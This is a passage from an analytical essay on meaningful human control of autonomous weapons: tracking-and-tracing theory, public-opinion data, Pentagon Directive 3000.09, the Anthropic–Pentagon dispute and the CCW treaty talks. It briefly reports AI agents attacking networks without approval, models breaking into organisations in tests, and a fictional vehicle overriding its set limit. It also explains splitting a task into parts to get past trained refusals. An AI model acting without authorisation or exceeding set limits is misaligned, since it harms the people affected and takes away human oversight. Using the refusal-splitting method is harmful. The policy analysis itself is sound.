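Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven offer two design guidelines, one for each condition. To satisfy tracking, designers should first work out whose reasons matter, which ones, and how reliably the system must respond to them. They can then improve the machine or simplify its surroundings. To satisfy tracing, designers also have to design institutions, including training and licences, and find out whether people can and will do their part. In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Veluwenkamp (2022) tried to resolve an ambiguity in the theory so that designers could apply it more easily.

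Other definitions are closer to a checklist. Hepworth and colleagues credit Merel Ekelhof and a second researcher, Eklund, with identifying four elements that existing definitions share:

- Operators have enough training and clear enough information to make informed decisions.
- They can intervene effectively, with enough time to understand the situation first.
- Designers have tested the system thoroughly, and it behaves predictably and reliably.
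- A system of accountability covers the weapon from its design to its retirement.

An inspector could check these requirements more easily than tracking. The two versions of the standard give different results for the search at sea, which satisfies tracking and tracing but fails the checklist because nobody can recall the weapon. A state that promised meaningful human control could therefore argue either that the search meets the standard or that it doesn't.

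Whether engineers can measure tracking in a learning system depends on which reason they want the system to respond to. Suppose they add a camera to the anti-radar weapon and train it to avoid hospitals. They can test it in simulated scenes that differ in only one respect.

| Where the radar stands | Attacks in 100 trials |
|---|---|
| In an open field | 96 |
| Beside a hospital with a helicopter pad | 3 |
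| Beside a hospital without a helicopter pad | 91 |
| Beside an empty warehouse with a helicopter pad | 4 |

The engineers would conclude from the first two tests alone that the weapon avoids hospitals, but the other two show that it avoids helicopter pads. This kind of test measures tracking in Nozick's sense, because the engineers change the relevant fact and check whether the weapon's behaviour changes with it.

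The engineers can run such tests only for facts they have thought of. They might include every hospital in the country but miss a school that a town has turned into a field hospital. Some judgments also have no agreed right answer. If six of ten experienced officers would attack a radar with two houses nearby, the engineers can measure how often the weapon agrees with the majority, but that agreement does not show whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive.

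### Vagueness and military planning

Liu and Xu report that the United States has criticised meaningful human control as subjective and ambiguous. The theory of tracking and tracing answers part of this criticism, because it explains why the sea search meets the standard and the town search does not. But it does not specify which reasons are relevant or how reliably a system must respond to them.

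Vague standards can work, as "reasonable care" does in negligence law. Drivers mostly know what it means because courts have applied it to thousands of accidents. Meaningful human control has no such body of decisions behind it, and wartime secrecy would make one slow to build. A rule that limited an anti-radar weapon to 30 minutes over open sea would be cruder than the theory of meaningful human control, but a commander could follow it and an investigator could tell whether she had.

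Another objection, associated with Ekelhof, is that the debate concentrates on the operator at the moment of attack and ignores how armed forces already plan attacks. In a 2016 paper that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss, Roorda argued that NATO's targeting procedures can keep autonomous weapons under enough control even if nobody takes part in the final stage. A commander who follows these procedures will use a weapon only where it will behave as she intends. If she uses it elsewhere, investigators can trace its actions back to her decision.

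Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that control can come from planning. The sea search depends entirely on it. But they object that Roorda assumes today's procedures will be adequate for any future weapon. Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, lists what a general would have to consider before sending an autonomous drone, including whether the enemy could tamper with its software, whether her staff could deactivate it immediately, and how well its operators understand it. A procedure can require her to judge all this even if she is unable to. The American military had procedures for reviewing targets before the Minab strike, but it kept revalidating the school as a target.

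### From control to command

Hepworth and colleagues think meaningful human control defeats the purpose of autonomy. They call it paradoxical to field autonomous systems and then limit them so that people can control them. An enemy will try to cut any radio link that control depends on, and waiting for a person gives up the advantage of speed.

Human control can make weapons less useful, as the arithmetic of a missile salvo showed earlier. But a limit can be justified even if it reduces a machine's usefulness, as speed limits for cars are. The objection also depends on defining control as a supervisory relationship in which an operator directly oversees the system and can intervene. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking and tracing conditions do not require such supervision, so the objection hardly applies to their theory.

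Hepworth and colleagues want to replace control with "meaningful human command". They credit the term to a 2023 paper by Devitt, who proposed that people set out in advance what a system may do in various situations, much as patients leave instructions about their future medical care. Their own version comes from mission command, a practice with roots in the Prussian army. A commander tells subordinates what to achieve, why, and within what limits, and lets them decide how.

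They illustrate it with a fictional battle in which enemy air defences prevent a helicopter from collecting a badly wounded soldier. The commander sends him to hospital in a driverless vehicle. The vehicle's software offers three routes, and the commander chooses a partly hidden one. He orders the vehicle to put concealment before speed and to notify him, with a recommendation, if a change of route would add more than 5% to the journey time. A fallen tree then blocks the track, and the detour would add 7%. The vehicle reports this, but the message doesn't get through at first, so the vehicle takes the detour without his approval. The commander approves the decision when the message arrives, and the soldier reaches the hospital.

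Most people would probably want the ambulance to take the detour, but the example does not carry over easily to weapons. The ambulance exceeded its limit because it had lost contact and its software ranked the overall mission above that limit. An attack drone designed on the same principle might lose its link, find its target just outside the permitted area, and attack. Designers would have to separate limits that a machine may trade against its mission from limits that it may never cross, which is Wiener's distinction between preferences and constraints. Calling the relationship "command" does not determine which limits belong in which group.

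Mission command also works among people partly because they share training and experience and can trust one another. Hepworth and colleagues accept that mutual trust does not apply to machines, and they rate shared understanding and the commander's intent as only partly applicable. A lieutenant who misreads her orders can explain herself and face punishment, but Sparrow argues that a machine cannot. Hepworth and colleagues reply that a chain of human decisions always leads to the use of such a system, so there is always a chain of responsibility. But the people in that chain may decide to use the system without understanding what it will do.

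One of their own examples shows how easily soldiers could misjudge a machine. An autonomous supply vehicle keeps following the platoon sergeant because a quirk in its training reward has made it favour familiar data when it chooses which beacon to follow, but the soldiers may come to think it is attached to him. Before a commander can rely on a machine to carry out her intent, someone has to check that it meets the tracking condition, meaning that it responds to that intent and not to something that usually accompanies it. The training they recommend for commanders would also help to meet the tracing condition. Their proposal is better understood as one way of achieving meaningful human control than as a replacement for it.

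### Public attitudes in nine countries

Most arguments about the standard come from specialists. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports an online survey of what the public thinks of military AI, conducted with 1,000 adults in each of nine countries between 28 January and 2 March 2026. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). Three of the uses involved lethal force, while the others, such as recommending safe evacuation routes, did not.

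The table gives average ratings for three of the six uses. The last column gives average agreement, also on a scale from 1 to 7, with the statement that machines should never be allowed to make life-and-death decisions without human control.

| Country | Analyse satellite images for supply routes | Identify targets for air strikes | Destroy enemy units without human intervention | Machines should never decide without human control |
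|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 5.50 | 5.41 | 4.98 | 5.49 |
| Taiwan | 5.40 | 5.38 | 5.06 | 5.71 |
| Spain | 5.30 | 5.22 | 4.87 | 6.09 |
| Italy | 5.19 | 5.04 | 4.65 | 6.14 |
| France | 5.39 | 5.03 | 4.42 | 6.12 |
| United States | 5.22 | 4.85 | 4.31 | 6.05 |
| Finland | 5.04 | 4.93 | 4.22 | 6.12 |
| Germany | 5.33 | 4.92 | 4.15 | 6.17 |
| United Kingdom | 5.08 | 4.67 | 3.89 | 6.13 |

The fully autonomous lethal system was the least popular of the six uses in every country, but its average rating fell below the scale's midpoint of 4 only in the United Kingdom. People were much more comfortable with software that picks targets for air strikes.

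General opinions about AI predicted support best. Respondents' average support for the six uses was 0.45 points higher for each additional point on a seven-point scale of how beneficial they thought AI was for society. A one-point increase in willingness to use military force went with 0.17 points more support. Moral opposition to autonomous weapons had almost no connection with average support for the six uses, but it predicted lower ratings for the fully autonomous lethal system. Unexpectedly, people who saw greater risks in AI supported its military use slightly more. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some of them may think their country needs a dangerous technology because its rivals will have it, but the survey could not test this.

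The averages probably overstate support, because they leave out people who did not answer, and those who rated none of the six uses tended to be more opposed to autonomous weapons. In France, 28.5% of respondents said they could not assess any of the six, compared with 6.6% in China. The survey also left out Ukraine, Russia and Israel, where people have had far more direct experience of these weapons. The question about the lethal system described it as a defence system, and an offensive one might well have scored lower.

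The last two columns seem to conflict, though a person can consistently give both answers. Americans, for example, strongly agreed that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control, but on average rated a system that kills without human intervention slightly above the midpoint. The two questions use different words, "control" and "intervention", and a person can want the first without demanding the second, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do. Some respondents may instead have agreed with the principle without thinking about cases. The survey does not show how many noticed the difference between the two words.

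## The American rules and the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

American policy on autonomous weapons also distinguishes human judgment from human intervention. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous weapons to allow people to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not ban these weapons or require a person to approve each attack. Senior officials must approve some of them before the armed forces develop or field them. In 2026 President Trump ordered an update of the directive, and the Pentagon had a dispute with Anthropic over whether a company may forbid the use of its AI in such weapons.

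### What "appropriate" judgment means

Deputy Defense Secretary Ashton Carter issued the directive in November 2012. A later deputy secretary, Kathleen Hicks, approved the current text in January 2023. An official called the revision "a clarification, not a major change", according to DoD ManTech, a Defense Department website.

The directive does not define "appropriate levels of human judgment". According to a 2016 American statement to the United Nations, cited by Just Security, the vagueness was deliberate because the right level depends on where and how a weapon operates. A commander may exercise this judgment well before the attack, when choosing the weapon, the area and the time. The officer who sent an anti-radar weapon over open sea for 30 minutes could therefore meet the standard, even though she could not recall the weapon.

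The directive does limit what happens after launch. A weapon must complete its attacks within a time and area consistent with its commander's intentions. If it can't, it must break off or ask an operator for more input. A weapon that uses AI must also comply with the Pentagon's ethical principles, one of which requires the ability to disengage or deactivate a deployed system that shows unintended behaviour. This requirement is hard to meet for a drone that has lost its radio link, unless the drone can detect such behaviour and shut itself down.

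### Which weapons need senior approval

Officials must first determine whether the directive covers a system, and then whether one of its exemptions applies. The table applies the 2023 text to several examples, mostly from earlier sections, as if the American military wanted to use them.

| System | Category | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Drone that finishes an attack on a truck its pilot marked | Semi-autonomous weapon | Not required |
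| Patriot in automatic mode, defending a base against a missile salvo | Supervised autonomous weapon for local defence | Not required |
| Supervised gun that picks out and fires at people approaching a base | Autonomous weapon | Required |
| Anti-radar weapon that searches the open sea without a link | Autonomous weapon | Required |
| Maven, which recommends targets | Not a weapon system | Outside the directive |
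| AI agents that break into computers | Cyberspace capability | Outside the directive |
| Naval mine | Mine | Outside the directive |

The gun needs senior review and the Patriot does not because the exemption for supervised defensive weapons covers only attacks on materiel, meaning equipment. A supervised weapon that selects people as targets needs review even if it only defends a base. Autonomous systems that use only non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment, such as some jammers, are also exempt.

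A weapon that needs senior review normally goes through it twice. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve it before formal development. The same officials must approve it again before fielding, except that the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the one for research and engineering. They check, among other things, that lawyers have reviewed the weapon and that its way of selecting targets accounts for risks to anything that is not a target. A substantial later change to its algorithms, targets or operating environment requires a new review. The deputy secretary can waive the whole process for urgent military need.

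It is unclear how much the reviews have restrained anyone. According to Human Rights Watch (2023), the Congressional Research Service found that no weapon was known to have gone through senior review by 2019. When asked in January 2023 whether any had done so since, a Pentagon official declined to comment on individual weapons. According to Just Security, there are no known reports that the United States has deployed an offensive, fully autonomous weapon, but the Pentagon has not directly denied it. The absence of known reviews could mean that nobody proposed such a weapon, that developers avoided proposing one because of the review, or that the reviews were secret.

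Human Rights Watch considers the 2023 directive an inadequate response to the legal and ethical risks. Breaking Defense's *DoD's clarified AI policy flashes 'green light' for robotic weapons* (2023) similarly emphasises that the directive still forbids no autonomous weapon. That is true, but a review process can stop a particular weapon without banning the whole category. The omissions in the process are a more serious weakness than the lack of a ban.

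A Patriot battery in automatic mode would need no senior review, even though one killed friendly airmen in 2003. The exemption is reasonable for defence against a salvo, and the weapon still has to pass tests. Excluding Maven is harder to justify. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software that combines sensor data and selects targets should itself count as a weapon system. If the directive had covered Maven, the Pentagon would have had to train staff in its limitations, and might have discovered before the Minab strike that some of them expected the software to flag old intelligence.

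Michael Horowitz, then a Pentagon official, told DefenseScoop (2023) that the directive left out cyber systems because other policies already governed them. It matters more now whether those policies provide for an equivalent review, because AI agents have since attacked computer networks without approval.

### What testing has to show

Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons both have to pass realistic tests, whether or not they need senior review. The tests must provide "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as expected against an enemy who adapts to it. Testers also have to look for unanticipated behaviour. The directive requires AI to be tested but leaves the detailed methods and pass marks to various Pentagon offices. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the directive does not cover specific testing protocols for AI.

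The directive asks designers to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while the weapon still achieves its mission, but it does not give a number. If officials allowed a weapon to attack the wrong object in no more than one mission in 1,000, testers would need about 3,000 realistic trials without a mistake to be 95% confident that it met this limit. At 200 trials a day, this would take 15 days.

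Suppose the enemy introduces a decoy that makes the weapon attack civilian trucks. Engineers retrain the software in a day, but repeating the full set of trials takes another 15 days. The directive requires that engineers be able to reprogram such a weapon quickly enough to correct its behaviour, and that testers check later changes for damage to critical safety features. Both requirements are sensible, but while the trials run, the commander must keep using a weapon with a known fault, use a new version whose faults nobody knows yet, or do without the weapon.

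### The order to update the directive

Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June. It gave Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth 90 days to issue an updated directive and required annual reviews after that. The new directive must "respect the chain of command" and follow the memorandum's general policy, which includes eliminating "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". The memorandum also requires testing and holds commanders accountable for protecting civil liberties. It does not specify whether a person must approve an attack, or whether the Pentagon should keep the standard of appropriate human judgment.

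The deadline was 3 September, but no updated directive appears to have been published by early December, so it is unclear what would change. The 2023 text is the latest public version, though the Pentagon may have replaced it without publishing the new one. The memorandum also ordered a classified annex on sensitive national security issues, which could contain relevant rules.

A week after Trump signed the memorandum, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Hegseth about the danger of a rushed update. He pointed out that if an American weapon killed civilians or soldiers in an allied country, that country might close its bases or airspace to American forces. An enemy could therefore try to manipulate a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an accident. So even someone who cares only about military strength has a strong reason to want careful testing.

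### New doctrine and a planned command

The Pentagon had already revised its targeting doctrine in April, without announcing it. According to the Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, a new chapter on the future of targeting states that the speed of war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The chapter also warns that relying exclusively on AI creates serious moral and legal dilemmas. It calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but does not provide them.

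The doctrine describes what the military expects to need and does not approve any weapon. A fully autonomous weapon would still have to go through the reviews in Directive 3000.09, unless the Pentagon has changed them. But doctrine influences what officers practise and what they ask engineers to build, so it may create pressure to approve such weapons later.

On 30 September, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the adoption of drones and robots across the armed forces. It would be the military's twelfth combatant command, Peniston (2026) reported in *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*. A memo of 30 November set a target of 1 October 2027 for the command's initial capability and a deadline of 7 January for giving Trump a nominee for commander, according to Vincent (2026) in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare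 Command*.

The command does not exist yet, and accounts differ on whether Congress has to authorise it. Vincent reports that creating a new command requires a law. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* argues that the president can create it under existing law, but that the Senate would have to confirm its commander and the special budget and purchasing powers Hegseth wants may require legislation. A Senate defence bill would authorise a similar command. In early December, Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* described support in Congress as "tenuous".

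The Pentagon is also speeding up approvals for weapons that shoot down drones. Under a memo Hegseth signed on 28 September, legal reviews of such weapons should take no more than 10 days once the lawyers have the information they need, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon. That is fair, since soldiers can die while waiting for approval. But officials who reject a request must sign an explanation, which gives them an extra reason to approve it.

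### Too few people to apply the rules

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, published a review of the Pentagon's responsible-AI work on 14 October. It found that the office in charge had filled only three of its 10 authorised posts by February, and that 29 of the 64 efforts in its strategy were unfinished in April, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). The council that coordinates this work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025.

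Directive 3000.09 requires any AI in weapons to be consistent with the same strategy, so reviewers have to check weapons against a plan that was 45% unfinished.

The GAO also surveyed officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Six had identified risks in using them in operations, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). That may be a good sign, since finding risks is part of their job. It is more worrying that three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment. Directive 3000.09 requires monitoring for weapons that go through senior review. But the 10 projects included tools as well as weapons, and some were at an early stage, so the survey does not show that any weapon broke the rules.

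### Anthropic's two limits

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. The two sides later negotiated over how the military could use Claude. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance inside the United States. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes.

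The talks failed. In February 2026 Trump and Hegseth accused Anthropic of endangering national security, and the government designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers whose products might endanger the systems that depend on them. The designation let the Pentagon remove Claude from its own systems and stop contractors from using it in Pentagon work.

The government had relied on two legal designations, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled one of the designations unlawful. She found that the government had punished the company for criticising its views on AI, according to the Associated Press's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026).

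On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing functions the Pentagon considered authorised. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, apparently a repost of an ABC News report, quotes her view that the law does not count "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk. It also quotes Lin's finding that the government had no "articulable basis" to believe that Anthropic would sabotage its model.

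Both rulings can stand because they concern different legal provisions. Katsas thought Anthropic might secretly change its product, while Henderson thought it had stated its terms openly. Neither ruling settled whether Claude would be safe in an autonomous weapon. The Pentagon can go on removing Claude from its systems, which is the power it wanted most. Anthropic said it was considering further review.

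### The maker's case

The best argument for Anthropic's limit on weapons is that a maker may know its system is too unreliable to use in them. The maker has the training records and the results of failed tests, while the buyer mostly sees the finished product. A language model can also behave well in one setting and badly in another. GPT-5.2, for example, behaved well in Payne's war games until there was a deadline. Anthropic's models broke into three organisations during tests in 2026, which suggests that even the maker can misjudge what its system will do, and that a buyer with less information should be more cautious.

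Limiting the military to lawful uses does not remove this concern. A commander can give a lawful order that the system then carries out badly. Directive 3000.09 also permits autonomous weapons, so a lawful-use limit would not keep Claude out of them. The ICRC argues that the law already forbids a weapon whose user cannot predict what it will do, but somebody has to recognise that a particular weapon is unpredictable, and its maker may be the first to know.

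However, knowing about a fault does not automatically give the maker a right to forbid a use. Anthropic could give the Pentagon its test results and let military testers reach their own conclusion. If the model later became reliable enough, this argument for the limit would no longer apply. The argument also does not support Anthropic's other limit, on mass surveillance. People object to mass surveillance because it harms privacy and freedom, and a more reliable system could make that harm worse.

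Anthropic could also say that it does not want to help with certain uses, however well its model works. Wiener took this position in 1947 when he withheld his wartime paper from a company working on a missile project, although he knew it could probably get a copy elsewhere. The Pentagon can also turn to other suppliers, and has reportedly connected xAI's Grok to Maven. One company's refusal may change which model the military uses without changing what the military does. Refusing can still alert other people to a danger, and a company does not have to do something it thinks is wrong just because a competitor will.

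### The government's case

The Pentagon's best argument is that if each supplier decided which lawful operations its products could support, companies would be making choices about war that nobody had elected them to make. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can question a defence secretary or cut the department's budget, but neither can dismiss the head of a private company for a bad military decision.

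A company may also lack the information to make those choices well. It usually cannot see classified intelligence, so if it could stop its software during an operation, it might not know enough about the situation to judge when to do so. Stopping the software at the wrong moment could kill soldiers who depend on it.

The term "fully autonomous weapons" also leaves some cases unclear. Suppose the military wanted to use a model in a defensive system that fires automatically during a missile salvo. Directive 3000.09 counts such a system as autonomous but exempts it from senior review. If the contract didn't address such systems, the two sides would need to decide long before an attack whether this one counted as a fully autonomous weapon.

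These are good reasons for the Pentagon to reject Anthropic's terms and buy from someone else, but weaker reasons to stop other contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work. For example, Anthropic does not gain a veto over air strikes when a contractor uses Claude to check the grammar in a maintenance manual. The Pentagon would have to argue that Anthropic might change the model in ways that damaged even this work. The appeals judges disagreed about whether an open refusal was evidence of that risk.

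### Contract terms and technical limits

A contract term sets out what the customer may do with a system, whereas a technical limit makes some uses harder or impossible. Suppose a company sells the military a model on condition that it never selects targets without human approval, and an officer uses it to select targets without that approval. The company may be able to sue or end the contract, but only after it finds out. If the model runs on a classified network, the company may never find out, in which case $t_{\text{notice}}$ in Wiener's timing condition is infinite.

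The company could instead build a limit into the system. If it runs the model on its own computers, it can watch for forbidden requests, block them, or withdraw the model. If it supplies updates, it can change the model's behaviour later. Before handing the model over, it can also train it to refuse certain requests, so that the refusals don't depend on the company monitoring its use.

NSPM-11 mainly concerns what companies can do to a system after delivery. It requires the government to ensure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system the military depends on, disable or degrade it, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* describes the memorandum as banning vendors "from pulling the plug". The memorandum also directs agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows,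 with companies that have repeatedly acted against its policies, though agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year.

A refusal trained into the model before the sale is a harder case, because the company does nothing after delivery and the government may have known about the restriction when it bought the model. Yet the appeals majority counted Claude's built-in restrictions among the reasons the model might be unreliable in military operations.

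Here "unreliable" has two meanings. A maker worries that the model will attack the wrong target, while a commander also worries that it will refuse to attack the right one. Directive 3000.09's definition of failure includes a system's inability "to perform as intended or designed", but a refusal may be what the designer intended and the opposite of what the commander intended. Which error is worse depends on the task. A refusal can be fatal within seconds in missile defence, but in planning a strike on a building, it may only mean that a person has to spend an hour doing the work.

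Users can also easily get around trained refusals by dividing a task into parts. A model might refuse to choose people to kill, but still label objects in photographs, rank them by how closely they match a description, and convert their positions into coordinates. Another program could combine the answers and launch a drone. Each request might look harmless. Stricter refusals would also block legitimate work, as existing safeguards did for Hugging Face's investigators.

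A designer therefore keeps only limited power over a system after handing it to someone else. Samuel could always correct his checkers program because he kept it. A military can do much the same with a model if it has the weights and people who know how to retrain it. If the military has only the right to use the model, the maker may be the only one able to correct a fault, and the maker would need the government's approval under NSPM-11 to make a material change.

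NSPM-11 defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". Under that definition, neither side could control such a weapon alone, because the military would see most of the outcomes and the maker would know best how to correct the model. Contracts could require makers to disclose known faults and stay available to fix them, and require the military to report failures without revealing the operations in which they happened. The Pentagon would need enough qualified people to read the warnings and test the fixes, which is difficult for an office with three of its 10 posts filled.

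## Treaty talks on autonomous weapons

The Pentagon's directive covers only American weapons, but governments have met in Geneva since 2014 to discuss rules that would also cover other countries' autonomous weapons. In September 2026 they agreed on a list of what such rules might contain, and in November they gave themselves two years to turn it into an "instrument", which could be anything from a treaty to a political declaration. They did not decide whether it will be legally binding.

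### The Convention and its consensus rule

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons which cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. Separate protocols cover particular weapons, such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, and the parties can add new protocols.

The Convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal, as Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* explains. A protocol binds only the states that join it, but a state that would never join a protocol on autonomous weapons can still stop the other parties from writing one under the Convention.

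Experts met informally in 2014, 2015 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In December 2016 the parties set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts, open to all of them. Its main early result was 11 guiding principles in 2019. They affirm that humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons and that people remain responsible for decisions to use them, because accountability cannot pass to a machine. The principles are not binding, and they do not define autonomous weapons or specify how much control people must have over them.

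In 2023 the parties told the group to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", according to the official record (United Nations, 2025). The group met formally for 30 days over three years to do this, under the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch. It finished in the early hours of 5 September 2026, though the official date was still 4 September because the chair had proposed stopping the clock.

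### What the experts agreed in September 2026

The agreed elements begin with a definition, which the group had failed for years to agree on. According to the United Nations transcript, In den Bosch stated his understanding on the last day, before the group adopted the text, that the definition depends on what a system "is capable of", whatever its designers built it for. The group had considered and rejected definitions based on a weapon's purpose or main function.

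This matters for weapons with several modes, such as the Altius drone. On the chair's reading, the drone seems to fall under the rules if it can attack without an operator, even if its owner never uses that ability. A Patriot battery would probably fall under them too, even while its crew approves each launch.

The definition excludes weapons that attack only a specific target or group of targets that people have chosen. In den Bosch explained that a "specific group" could be a particular formation that the attackers have identified, but not a whole class of targets from which the weapon itself selects. The Pentagon makes much the same distinction.

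The elements also include prohibitions. The most important one in the July draft forbade using an autonomous weapon if its effects could not be anticipated and limited as humanitarian law requires. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the adopted text restricts systems that cannot comply with that law. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that provisions containing "must" only reflect obligations states already have. If that is right, the prohibitions clarify existing law without adding to it.

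For weapons that the law allows, the elements require "control and human judgment" to ensure compliance. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal* (2026) had recommended putting "human" before both nouns. Without that change, a state could argue that a boundary enforced by software is control. The Italian delegate said that people may exercise judgment and control directly or indirectly, and Türkiye denied that the text requires constant direct control. The officer who sent an anti-radar weapon over open sea for half an hour would probably satisfy this standard.

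The group removed several provisions from earlier drafts. The table is based on Human Rights Watch's account and on what the French delegate told a meeting the following week, as recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

| Subject | Drafts and earlier discussions | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|
| Predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability | Required in the July draft | Removed |
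| Changes a weapon makes to its own mission parameters | Only a person may change them | No limit |
| Legal review of weapons after modification | Under discussion | Left for later |
| Design and development | Covered | Removed |
| Ethical considerations | Mentioned | Removed |

Human Rights Watch blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening the text. Some delegations also objected to the four terms in the first row on legal grounds. In den Bosch acknowledged on 3 September that these delegations did not regard them as agreed terms of humanitarian law or think everyone understood them the same way, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Removing the terms does not make an unpredictable weapon lawful, since a commander must still anticipate and limit its effects, but keeping them would have given engineers something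 definite to test for.

The adopted text instead requires that people can understand how a weapon will be used and what effects to expect in different circumstances. In den Bosch had changed his draft to say that the weapon "can be understood" because, he said, an understanding is difficult to ensure. That wording does not address Wiener's worry that understanding may come too late. A weapon that takes a laboratory six months to explain can be understood, but not in time for an officer who has to launch it the same day.

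The gap is widest for weapons that change after deployment. Suppose lawyers approve a drone in January, and in March it learns from combat footage to treat pickup trucks as military vehicles. The agreed elements do not settle whether the lawyers must review it again, and they contain no equivalent of the American rule on retesting. France and the United States named the review of modified weapons as unfinished work.

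### The Red Cross proposal

The ICRC accepted the July draft as a basis for negotiations but wanted two additions that go beyond existing law.

One proposed rule would ban autonomous weapons that target people. It covers any weapon that is "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons" or whose target profile represents a person. The wording closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 treaty banning such mines. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which these weapons would not create a serious risk of unlawful attacks on civilians or on wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also fears that police forces, armed groups and criminals would acquire them.

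The other addition would limit autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. Unlike a bus carrying soldiers, these are unlikely to become civilian before the weapon arrives.

Under these rules, an army could not use an unsupervised gun that fires at people approaching its base, or send a drone to pick out propane tanks at a petrol station, as Russian operators apparently did in Zaporizhzhia. It could still use a weapon that hunts for military radars at sea. The rules would not protect a hospital next to a radar truck, because the truck is military by nature wherever it is parked. To protect the hospital, the ICRC relies on limits on where and for how long a weapon may search.

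The main drawback of the ICRC's position is that soldiers would lose a defence that might save them. If infantry attack a remote post after jamming has cut its communications, a gun that can fire by itself could protect the few people inside. The ICRC would prohibit such a gun because it cannot reliably recognise an attacker who surrenders. Giving up the gun is reasonable to protect civilians and surrendering soldiers, but governments with few troops and long borders may not accept it.

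### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The Seventh Review Conference of the Convention opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 and ended in the early hours of 21 November after overnight talks. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. Before the conference, Human Rights Watch (2026) reported that it, Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, wanted a new protocol within a year.

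The states instead gave the expert group a mandate for 2027 and 2028. Anews reports that the group will develop an instrument on how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons and how states should implement it, along with other possible measures. In 2028 the group is to recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether it should become a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said that states "at least have a mandate" to "elaborate within two years", according to Anews.

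The conference president, Julien Thoni, told reporters that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate". Yeni Şafak, which relays the Swiss broadcaster RTS, gives its replacement, "elaborate", as "develop", probably because of a different translation. States usually negotiate a treaty with the expectation that they will sign and ratify it, but they can elaborate a treaty, guidelines or a declaration. The new verb thus let states that want a treaty and states that oppose one accept the same mandate, much as the vagueness of "meaningful human control" had helped that phrase to spread.

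The parties had already used the word "elaborate" in 2021, when they asked the group to elaborate "possible measures", a mandate that appears in the United Nations' *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022). In 2023 they asked for elements of an instrument, and in 2026 for the instrument itself. This progress took five years, and the states still have not settled the question that divides them most.

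### Why governments disagree

Russia told the meeting in September that it saw no convincing reason for new restrictions or prohibitions. It argued that existing law fully applies, that autonomous weapons can reduce harm, and that each state should decide for itself how people control them. Letting each state decide would leave little for a shared standard to require. Russia could say that the drone in Zaporizhzhia was under human control because its operators had picked the petrol station, and no other state could cite a rule to the contrary. According to the Ukrainian outlet LB.ua, the Guardian reported that Russia deliberately drew out the November talks to prevent stricter limits.

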